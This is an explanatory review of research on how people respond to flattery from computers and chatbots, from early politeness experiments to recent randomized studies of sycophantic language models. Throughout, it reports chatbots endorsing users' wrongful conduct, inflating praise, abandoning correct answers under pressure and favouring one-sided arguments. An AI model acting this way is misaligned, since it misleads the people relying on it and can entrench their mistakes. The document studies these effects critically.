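Researchers were studying how people respond to praise from machines long before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. They started from the "computers are social actors" theory. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers aren't people. Their explanation was that the human brain evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially really was a person. To test the theory, they repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people.

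In one of these experiments, a computer taught 22 people facts about American life, tested them and then told them it had done a great job. Half evaluated the computer on the same machine and half on a different one across the room. Those who used the same machine gave it better ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, much as people are kinder about a teacher when speaking to that teacher. All the participants had extensive experience with computers, and all denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to one.

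Reeves and Nass asked whether participants were being polite to the programmer, and none reported having thought of the programmer. Those who used two machines also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness towards that person should have raised the ratings on either machine. If people forget the programmer when a computer asks for their opinion, they may also forget the company when a chatbot compliments them.

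The theory that people treat computers like people doesn't settle whether they discount a machine's flattery, because they might also suspect the machine of having a motive. But Reeves and Nass thought that remembering a computer is only a machine takes effort and is hard to keep up. By the same reasoning, people should enjoy a compliment more readily than they doubt it.

### Praise from a computer that could not judge

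Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested flattery directly by having 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Each person received supposedly sincere praise, praise they knew had nothing to do with how well they were doing, or plain feedback with no praise. Nass and Yen, who retell the experiment in their later book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, add that the researchers had told people that the flattering computer could not evaluate them.

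Participants then reported their mood, how well they thought they had done, what they thought of the interaction and how they regarded the computer. On all four measures, people who knew the praise was empty gave more positive answers than those who got plain feedback. They responded much like the people who thought the praise was sincere. According to Nass and Yen, they even considered the flattering computer to be as smart as the accurate one.

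Participants' ratings of their own performance are the most surprising result. People can reasonably enjoy a compliment and like the computer that gave it, but praise unrelated to their performance should not change their opinion of their work. If the result is right, people can know that praise is empty and still fail to correct their judgment for it. Perhaps the praise cheered them up, and their good mood led them to rate everything more highly, including themselves. They may also have stopped thinking about what the researchers had told them once the compliments began.

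Fogg and Nass's experiment is less informative about motives. Participants knew that the praise was empty but had no particular reason to think that anyone stood to gain from it, so the experiment came closer to testing flattery without a motive than self-interested flattery.

The study was also very small, with 41 people, or about 14 per group if the researchers divided them evenly. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's d is about 1.1. The effect of the empty praise was therefore either very large or exaggerated by chance. The evidence that both kinds of praise worked about equally well is even weaker, because the true difference could easily have been as large as d = 0.7 in either direction even if the two groups' averages had been identical. The study therefore provides little support for Nass and Yen's advice to praise others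 freely and regardless of accuracy.

### Experience, easy tasks and suspicion

Later experiments found the effect in some people and settings but not in others. In 2004, Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles compared experienced and inexperienced computer users and found that only highly experienced users reacted to a computer's flattery as people react to flattery from humans. These users tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, felt better after the flattery and rated the computer's performance more highly. Johnson and Gardner report in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (2005) that most people in an informal survey had expected experienced users to be less likely to treat a computer like a person, because they would see it as a tool.

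Social responses to a computer can also be unfriendly. In their own experiment with 60 students, Johnson and Gardner told some that the computer was a member of their team. Experienced students in this group rated the computer's information lower and followed its suggestions less than experienced students in the other groups. The researchers suggest that these students treated the computer as an unwelcome team-mate. The differences appeared only after the researchers separated the students by experience, which left 28 experienced students across three conditions.

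In a 2006 study, Mishra had computers praise or criticize people after easy and hard tasks, and found that people took the feedback at face value. When the feedback comes from another person, praise for an easy task can be insulting because it suggests that the speaker didn't expect much, and criticism for failing a hard task can be flattering for the opposite reason. Mishra's participants preferred the computer's praise even when they had done something trivial.

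Mishra's participants apparently did not wonder why the computer had praised them, as we do when a colleague praises us for something trivial. This is the most direct sign that people skip a step on which discounting often depends. It also counts against the idea that people treat computers just like people. However, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise?*, got results more in line with research on human conversation. People who received written criticism from a computer reported higher ability and motivation and saw the computer as more intelligent. The two experiments leave it unclear how much people read into a computer's feedback.

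People can become suspicious of a flattering computer. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Lee, 2008), participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some received only factual feedback, while others also received compliments on their performance. The compliments made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. They also improved people's impressions of the computer, but only among women and only when it communicated through text and a cartoon character instead of synthetic speech.

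So a flattering computer can become better liked and less influential at the same time, just as people can like a salesman without trusting him. Lee's participants had been told to expect errors, which may have led them to treat the compliments as a warning sign. They could have become suspicious without believing that the computer wanted something from them, because it might be wrong and was being oddly nice about their answers.

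### The politeness experiment thirty years later

A replication has since cast doubt on the theory behind this research. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, following the scripts of the version published in 1994. That version had ten people in each group, who gave the computer an average rating of 5.6 when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on another. In the replication both averages were 5.7, and Cohen's d was −0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.3, so a small effect is still possible, but not one close to the size of the original.

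Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original participants used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that commented on its own performance must have been new to them. But the replication doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that the original result was a fluke in a small sample. The novelty explanation also fits poorly with the 2004 finding that experienced users responded more strongly to flattery.

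Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers share data, and were therefore polite on both machines. The ratings are consistent with this, since people who answered on a different computer were more positive than those in the original experiment, while those who answered on the same computer gave about the same ratings as before. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the two experiments took place in different countries almost three decades apart.

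A failure to find that people are polite to computers doesn't show that flattery from computers has stopped working. People have reason to spare a computer's feelings only if they somehow treat it as having them, but they can enjoy a compliment without assuming anything about its source. Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment needs its own replication, with at least as many participants as Heyselaar's study.

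Chatbots may also be a better test of the theory than desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots because they are new and give off more social cues than a desktop computer could. This is an expectation, though, and Shechtman and Horowitz found in *Media Inequality in Conversation* that people put less effort into the relationship with a conversation partner when they believed it was a computer.

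### Whether users see a motive today

Vennemeyer and colleagues write that users generally don't see praise from AI as strategic. They cite two works for this, but neither examined praise from chatbots.

*Exploring Motivators for Trust in the Dichotomy of Human—AI Trust Dynamics* (Gerlich, 2024) reports a survey of 451 people about trust in AI. Among the reasons for trusting AI, 41% of responses mentioned that a machine "has no interest". People who believe this would have little reason to look for an ulterior motive behind an AI's compliment. But the survey didn't ask about compliments, and 29% of respondents had no trust in AI at all.

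*Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) reports five studies of flattery and sincere praise from service robots and human staff in shops. Customers were more receptive to flattery from a robot but preferred sincere praise from a human. They attributed a person's flattery to selfishness and a person's sincere praise to kindness, while a robot seemed to them to have no motive for either. The lack of a perceived motive therefore makes a robot's flattery less suspect, but it also makes its sincere praise less valuable.

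Giving the robot a more human appearance made no difference to this, but drawing attention to its thought processes led customers to see more of a motive and to prefer praise to flattery more strongly. Many chatbots now show users a version of their reasoning before they answer, which could have a similar effect, although a shop robot is rather different from a chatbot consulted about a business plan.

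Studies of chatbots have had mixed results. In the research published in *Science*, participants often described flattering chatbots as fair and honest, according to PsyPost's *artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. But University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports that people grew sceptical of a chatbot that both changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them. Some forum users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) felt that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position.

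The sceptics in the last two studies seem to have reacted to a pattern in what the chatbot wrote. Such a pattern is enough reason to discount flattery, and it may be a better guide than motive because the chatbot's habits are easier to observe than anyone's reasons for them.

### Correcting for a habit

Measurements by Vennemeyer and colleagues give some idea of what a user would have to correct for. They sorted conversations into ten groups by how much praise the user's contribution warranted. In GPT‑5.4's conversations, the top group warranted about 200 times as much praise as the bottom group but received only about four times as much. The model's praise therefore contains some information about quality, but a user who sees a single reply will find it hard to extract, because she doesn't know how warmly the chatbot would have responded to a much worse plan.

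The kind of praise is a more practical clue to whether it is deserved. Compliments on a user's insight, such as calling an idea nuanced or original, were the most common and the most inflated. Depending on the model, they appeared in 19.5% to 44.0% of all responses and were excessive in 17.2% to 43.0% of all responses, so most of them were probably undeserved. Praise for achievement, such as getting something right, appeared in 13.0% to 22.9% of responses but was excessive in only 4.2% to 5.0%. The test set contained many weak contributions, which makes unearned compliments more likely, but that applies to both kinds.

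The models mostly praised the user's work and seldom the user's character or effort. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that this may make the excess praise harder to detect with general measures of positive tone. Users may also find it harder to notice, because "this is a strong, nuanced plan" sounds more like an assessment than "you are brilliant" does.

When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the same message, excessive praise rose from 10.0% to 13.9% of responses for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B. This may be because the models treat the question as a request for reassurance.

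The café owner can use this without deciding what the chatbot or its maker wants. If she asks for its opinion and it calls her plan unusually insightful, she should give that almost no weight. If it confirms that she added up her monthly costs correctly, she can take that more seriously, and she can check the sum herself.

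## What flattering chatbots do to judgment

The café owner needs to correct for a chatbot's praise only if it would otherwise change her mind. Researchers have tested whether flattery changes people's minds by randomly assigning thousands of them to more or less flattering chatbots and measuring what they concluded afterwards. The results appear to conflict. In some experiments, a flattering chatbot made people surer that they were right and more extreme in their opinions. In the broadest one, an ordinary chatbot that flattered its users brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared flattering chatbots with different things.

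### Advice on personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take their users' side. They gave 11 language models, including GPT‑4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 descriptions of things people had done or were considering. They then calculated what share of each model's answers endorsed the action, leaving out answers that took no clear side.

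Models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford (2026), this figure averages two sets of prompts. The underlying numbers are differences in percentage points:

- *General advice (3,027 questions).* Human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models did so 48 points more often on average, or about 87% of the time.
- *Posts from r/AmITheAsshole (2,000).* On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the readers had condemned, so the human rate was zero by design. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases.

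A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts and had no human comparison. Models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The gap on general advice depends on which humans the models are compared with. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the human answers came from top-voted Reddit commenters and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people's friends. The typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the 3,027 questions.

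Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, in which readers had condemned the author but GPT‑4o had not. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

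The table gives the difference that the endorsing reply made compared with the critical one, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
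| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

For people discussing their own conflicts, the intervals imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 for willingness to repair. The chatbot changed what people thought of their conduct more than what they planned to do about it. It also affected their letters to the other person, in which 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

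One reason may be that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Someone who had complained about her sister for eight rounds might have softened if the chatbot had asked how the sister saw it.

Whether the reply was warm and human-like or machine-like made no detectable difference to either judgment when the message was the same. It also didn't matter whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it, although they trusted the supposed human more, especially on integrity (by 1.09 points). Lower trust in the source therefore did not protect participants from its influence. However, participants who considered the adviser more objective were influenced more.

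Compared with people who discussed their own conflicts with the critical chatbot, those who talked to the endorsing one also rated its answers 0.46 points higher in quality and trusted its ability (0.43 points) and integrity (0.45 points) more. They were 0.61 points more willing to return to it with similar questions, an increase of about 13%.

### The missing middle

All these differences are between people whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour and people whose chatbot criticized it. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as endorsement. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure.

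The reported percentages imply that people who received endorsement rated themselves at about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 in the three experiments, while those who received criticism averaged about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. The effect was smallest in the live chat because the criticized group rated itself higher there. This is probably because people defend their own conduct harder than that of someone they are imagining.

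Suppose people who had talked to nobody about their conflict would also have rated themselves at 5.2. Endorsement would then have had no effect, and the whole difference would have come from criticism. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2, the whole difference would have come from endorsement. In both cases, a critical chatbot would have led to more apologies than an endorsing one, which matters to anyone designing a chatbot, but flattery would have changed people's minds only in the second case.

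Participants' belief that they were right also doesn't show that they were. Reddit readers had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody judged the real ones, and some of those participants may have done nothing wrong. A chatbot instructed to criticize would have made them doubt themselves too.

Including a neutral chatbot can better isolate the effect of endorsement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week study, compares a chatbot that supports the user's views with one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The chatbots get the same instructions on tone, and two of the experiments add a chatbot that challenges the user. Users may still hear a neutral reply as mild support, so even this comparison could understate the effect.

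### Political opinions

Political experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did include people who received neither support nor criticism. Across three experiments, 3,285 Americans had short conversations with chatbots about divisive subjects. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design of the first, in which 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after talking to GPT‑4o. The researchers assigned them to one of four conversations:

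- a chatbot with instructions to validate their perspective
- a chatbot with instructions to question their beliefs
- GPT‑4o with no special instructions
- a chatbot that talked about owning cats and dogs

A control group discussed pets, to measure how much opinions would shift if people didn't discuss guns. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that compared with this group, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT‑4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would.

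Nearly half of the roughly five-point gap between the validating and disagreeable chatbots came from the disagreeable one. Without the conversation about pets for comparison, the researchers would have seen only the total gap. Disagreement could also account for part of the gap in the conflict experiments, though its share there might be quite different.

A shift of 2.68 points after one short conversation is small, but it is notable because most Americans have heard the main arguments about guns many times and have had years to settle on a view. The second experiment used GPT‑5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

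Talking to a sycophantic chatbot also made participants more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The researchers decided at random who received the flattery, unlike in Park and colleagues' study of chief executives. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that they noticed bias mainly when it went against them.

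### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how people respond to accurate and agreeable chatbots. They compared four versions of the same model, GPT‑5.4‑mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, a mildly sycophantic one to disagree only gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

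The instructions greatly affected how well the model withstood pressure. When a simulated user kept insisting on a different answer, the objective version ended with the correct answer on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary one on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. Without pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. Another test presented the model with each side of the same conflict in separate conversations. The strongly sycophantic version told both parties they were in the right in 62.7% of cases, the ordinary version in 24.6% and the objective one in 19.4%.

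Two hundred people then discussed three proposals with one of the four chatbots: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the chatbots. People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot but only 3.6% with the ordinary one. But it also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic chatbot, so more flattery did not consistently prevent drops in confidence.

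With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. A simple comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.6 or more, though having three discussions per person raises that chance somewhat. The results therefore don't conflict with the small shifts that Rathje and colleagues found.

In a separate study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They asked a chatbot for feedback at least twice and then revised their drafts. People who used the objective chatbot added 14.7 words on average, while those who used the mildly sycophantic one added 6.7. But the final emails were about equally good whichever chatbot people used, according to another language model that graded them without being told which one it was. Emails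 like these may be too easy for honest criticism to help much.

The objective chatbot's users liked it least. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.66 for respectfulness, while users of the strongly sycophantic chatbot rated theirs 4.47. For trustworthiness, the objective chatbot scored 3.73 and the ordinary chatbot scored 4.26. Naveed and Fain call this the "accuracy–approval gap". They measured accuracy and approval in separate sets of tasks, so nobody knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. The instructions also changed the chatbots' tone as well as how much they agreed with users, so people may have disliked the objective chatbot's tone more than its disagreement.

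### Thirty decisions

The strongest evidence against the view that flattering chatbots entrench their users comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026. They borrowed 30 decisions from earlier research, most of which other economists had proposed, so they could not pick cases that favoured a particular result. The decisions included investing money, estimating a tax bill, choosing how much extra to pay for a hybrid car and sharing $3 with a stranger. Many involved real payments. Each person made ten of them, in the following steps:

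1. The participant read about the decision and indicated which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
2. They then either talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or had no chat. The researchers randomly varied this from decision to decision. Conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes.
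3. They made the final decision and rated their confidence in it.

Both chatbots ran on GPT‑4o or GPT‑5.2. The more sycophantic one had an added instruction to help people feel confident in the direction they were leaning and in their reasons. The ordinary one was already sycophantic. On average, it was more flattering than critical in all 30 decisions, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. The added instruction raised that share to 77%.

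If flattery entrenches people, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to a chatbot. Without a chat, their final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.28), or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Its confidence interval runs from a narrowing of 0.10 to a widening of 0.04, so it is unlikely to have moved people much further apart.

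The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions with the ordinary chatbot. The clearest exception was how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the gap widened, though chance could explain a single such result. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the change in the gap did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with and without a correct answer.

Few experts expected this. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart. They had just answered survey questions about sycophancy, which may have led them to give it more weight.

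A narrower gap between people's choices doesn't always mean better decisions. A chatbot could pull everyone towards the same mistake, and it isn't obvious that a generous person and a stingy one both decide better when they give similar amounts. But on the seven decisions with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices also moved closer together when the chatbot stated more objective facts. So users apparently learned something from it, even though it favoured their side.

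Participants did not want more flattery either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Naveed and Fain likewise found that participants rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. People seem to prefer agreeable chatbots to critical ones, but ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as people want.

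### How users could correct for the usual slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the narrowing with their model, in which users correct for the slant they expect. Suppose two people are planning similar cafés on the same street. One expects 40 customers a day and the other expects 20. The chatbot's honest estimate is 30, but it shifts this towards what the user already believes, so it tells the optimist 34 and the pessimist 26.

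If the optimist and the pessimist both know that the chatbot usually shifts its estimate four customers toward the user's view, both work out that its actual estimate is 30. If they then give that estimate and their own view equal weight, the optimist ends up at 35 and the pessimist at 25, so the gap between them falls from 20 customers to 10.

Now let the chatbot shift its estimate by ten while the owners still expect four. It tells them 40 and 20. They subtract four and get 36 and 24, then settle on 38 and 22. The gap shrinks only to 16, because the unexpected part of the flattery works on them. In general,

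change in gap = w × [2(β − β̄) − gap]

where w is the weight users give to the chatbot's estimate, β is how far the chatbot shifts it and β̄ is the shift they expect. When the two shifts are equal, the flattery cancels out and the gap narrows. It widens only if the unexpected part of the shift is more than half the original gap, which in this example means more than ten customers.

The experiment's results fit this if people expected roughly the slant of the ordinary chatbot. If so, users gave the chatbot's advice a weight of about 21%, since the gap of 1.03 narrowed by 0.22. The more sycophantic chatbot was then more slanted than they expected, which cancelled most of the benefit.

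But the gap can narrow even if people don't correct for flattery. If the two owners took 34 and 26 at face value, they would settle on 37 and 23, a gap of 14 instead of 20. The chatbot's estimates are closer together than the owners' own, so giving them any weight brings the owners closer. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less often. This is better evidence for correction, since regular use could have taught them to expect the slant. But it is only a correlation, and regular users may also have been better at getting useful information from the chatbot.

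The model also assumes that users know which way the chatbot shifts its estimates and can subtract the shift. Correcting for facts that the chatbot leaves out is much harder, as the simulations of selective reporting showed.

### Why the experiments differ

The next table sets out what each main result compares. "Sycophantic" means that the researchers instructed the chatbot to support the user.

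| Subject | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own conflict | Sycophantic | Critical chatbot | More convinced of being right |
| Politics | Sycophantic | Chat about pets | Slightly more extreme |
| Politics | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Policy proposals | Sycophantic | Ordinary or objective chatbot | No detectable difference in how often opinions changed |
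| 30 decisions | Sycophantic | No chat | Gap about the same |
| 30 decisions | Ordinary | No chat | Gap narrower |

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion of a single experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic of their two chatbots left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did. If they had compared only the chatbots, they could have correctly reported that sycophancy drives people apart. But they also included a group with no chat, and people who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot were no further apart than people who decided alone.

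A user deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all needs a comparison with no chat, but a company deciding whether to make its chatbot less sycophantic needs a comparison between more and less sycophantic versions. The results of the second comparison mostly suggest that less sycophancy would help, provided that users don't react to a critical chatbot by ignoring it or leaving.

The strength of the chatbots' instructions can explain some of the remaining differences. Ordinary chatbots did not entrench people in either the political experiment or the 30 decisions, while chatbots instructed to validate people had a small effect in the political experiment. But instruction strength doesn't explain away the results of the conflict experiments. Although Cheng and colleagues had to instruct their chatbot to endorse users' actions, they checked that it did so about as often as commercial models,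 so its behaviour was close to what people would encounter in everyday use.

The ordinary chatbot in the 30 decisions was more sycophantic than most. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones as of September 2026, and about three-quarters were less sycophantic. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

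The subject probably matters too, because a chatbot knows more about some questions than others. It can tell an investor how much shares tend to fluctuate, which is useful even if it favours her plan. But when someone describes an argument with his sister, the chatbot has only his version of events. If it agrees with him, it mostly repeats his own account in what looks like an independent opinion. He may not think to discount a slant he introduced himself, especially if he regards the chatbot as objective.

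This would explain why the moral decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment turned out like the others. Someone deciding how much to give a stranger described the whole situation to the chatbot, including the rules, and had no history with the stranger to describe unfairly. The explanation is still a guess, but researchers could test it by having people discuss their own conflicts with an ordinary chatbot, a critical one or none, and giving some of the chatbots the other person's account as well.

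Flattery may also raise people's confidence without changing their choices. In the decisions without a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot raised people's certainty by 0.13 standard deviations and the more sycophantic one raised it by 0.20. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up no further apart with the sycophantic chatbot than with no chat. Extra certainty can be reasonable when a chatbot has supplied good information. The further increase from the sycophantic chatbot is harder to justify, because it gave people fewer facts and more encouragement.

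### Praise, agreement and selected arguments

The experiments that try to separate the effects of praise, agreement and selected arguments mostly suggest that the arguments are the main influence on what people conclude.

The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, with 1,183 people, was the most direct attempt to separate the effect of facts from that of validation. Some chatbots gave facts along with their validation or disagreement, and others gave no facts. When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who had talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

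The experiment found no significant difference between sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots when they gave no facts, but supportive words alone could still have a small effect that it did not detect. An effect can be significant in one pair of groups and not in another even when its true size is similar in both. A direct test of whether the facts mattered would check whether they significantly increased the difference between the two kinds of chatbot.

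Conlon and Schwardmann also compared the parts of sycophancy by having a language model rate each conversation for supporting arguments, agreement and flattery. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people stayed with their initial leaning, and flattery was the worst predictor. With the ordinary chatbot, more flattery made no detectable difference once the other two ratings were taken into account. With the more sycophantic chatbot, flattery predicted that people would stay closer to their initial leaning about as well as agreement did.

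These are correlations, and flattery's influence may look weak partly because flattery is hard to measure. When two human raters scored the same conversations, their scores for flattery had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.42 for their scores for agreement, and noisy measurement tends to make a real influence look smaller. The researchers also tested whether support makes criticism easier to accept, and found no evidence that opposing arguments worked better when they came with more supporting ones.

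Selected evidence also made people less likely to find the rule in the number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths, even when the chatbot had no instructions to praise them.

Judgments about oneself may be different. Facts about gun control give people no reason to think they are more intelligent than average, so validation is a more likely cause of the inflated self-ratings in the political experiments. The chatbot's remark that 300 cyclists pass the site every day probably threatens the café owner's forecast more than its compliment about her rare eye for the market. The compliment could still do harm later if it makes her slower to change a failing plan, as overconfidence seems to have done with the chief executives.

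## Whether flattery makes people rely on a chatbot more

The chatbot's praise for her café plan could also affect how the owner treats its advice on other things, such as her lease. She might say that she trusts the chatbot, and follow its suggestion to ask for a shorter term. She might also accept its mistaken view that the landlord has to pay for repairs, and go back to it the next evening instead of ringing a solicitor. Researchers have used all of these as measures of trust or reliance:

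- *Stated trust* is what people say about the chatbot in a questionnaire.
- *Following advice* is how often people do what the chatbot suggests.
- *Following wrong advice*, or over-reliance, covers only the cases in which the suggestion is bad.
- *Returning* is choosing to use the chatbot again, or saying that one intends to.

These measures don't always change together. A person may distrust a chatbot but keep using it because it is quick, or like one but ignore its advice. Following more advice is helpful when the advice is good, so only the third measure shows harm directly.

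### Obvious flattery and stated trust

An early experiment found that people lose trust in a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT and half a version instructed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could skip it for the other two.

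Of the 50 people using standard ChatGPT, 47 consulted the chatbot every time and gave its answer, compared with 29 of the 50 using the agreeable version. Stated trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, though by less than one point on a five-point scale. The fall was clear only among participants who learned the correct answers during the experiment. With about 25 people in each half of that group, the experiment could easily have missed a fall among the others.

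Sixteen of the people who never learned the correct answers used the agreeable chatbot for all three questions and gave its answer each time. Fifteen of them said that its answers were not reliable or accurate, and twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them. They appeared to rely on a chatbot they distrusted, but when a chatbot repeats a user's guess, she can give its answer just by keeping her own, so the 29 people may have relied on themselves.

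Carro also rejected the work of 70 more participants, some of them because the agreeable chatbot had given accurate answers instead of agreeing. Only one group could lose participants for this reason, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The chatbot's agreement was also highly exaggerated, and many participants blamed the special version or its instructions for its behaviour. Most said they would keep using language models.

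Later experiments with less blatant sycophancy have often found no loss of trust. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot that endorsed their conduct more than one that criticized it. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, examined when agreement starts to look insincere. The University of Florida reported that people in this experiment grew sceptical of a chatbot that both complimented them and shifted to agree with them.

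In it, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. After that, some versions gave only arguments for the participant's side, while others kept presenting both sides. Independently of this, some versions offered praise such as "That's an excellent point!" and others avoided praise and emotion. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity from 1 to 7, for instance by saying whether its messages had seemed insincere:

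| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Took the participant's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreeing with the participant made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less authentic. People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. According to Sun and Wang's statistical model, agreement therefore raised trust in the neutral chatbot and lowered it in the complimentary one. The same pattern held for people's intention to use the chatbot again.

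Their explanation draws on Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model. A single friendly signal doesn't make people suspicious, but several together begin to look like a tactic. Participants had also just seen the chatbot give a balanced view. When it dropped that view in a sober tone, they could think their arguments had persuaded it, but when it also gushed over them, the simpler explanation was that it wanted to please them.

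The evidence for this is moderate. Judging by the published standard errors, each of the two differences in the table, taken alone, could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that agreement had a different effect in the two tones (p = 0.033). Participants also barely distinguished the tones, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81 on a scale of how warm, polite and complimentary it was. Because they rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, trust may have shaped their view of authenticity instead of the other way round.

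Compliments also gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with higher trust. An effusive chatbot may therefore gain trust through that sense of contact but lose some of it by seeming insincere.

If Sun and Wang are right, very obvious flattery loses some of its influence, but quiet agreement does not. The café owner might laugh at "What a brilliant plan!" but accept "The location and the pricing are sound". The second reply can be just as slanted, but its tone gives her no reason to check it.

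### Following bad advice

How much bad advice people follow depends on two things:

bad advice followed = bad advice given × share of it that the user follows

Flattery could increase either one. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) mostly found an increase in the first. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Students used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, in varying order. For each program, they first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work with the chatbot.

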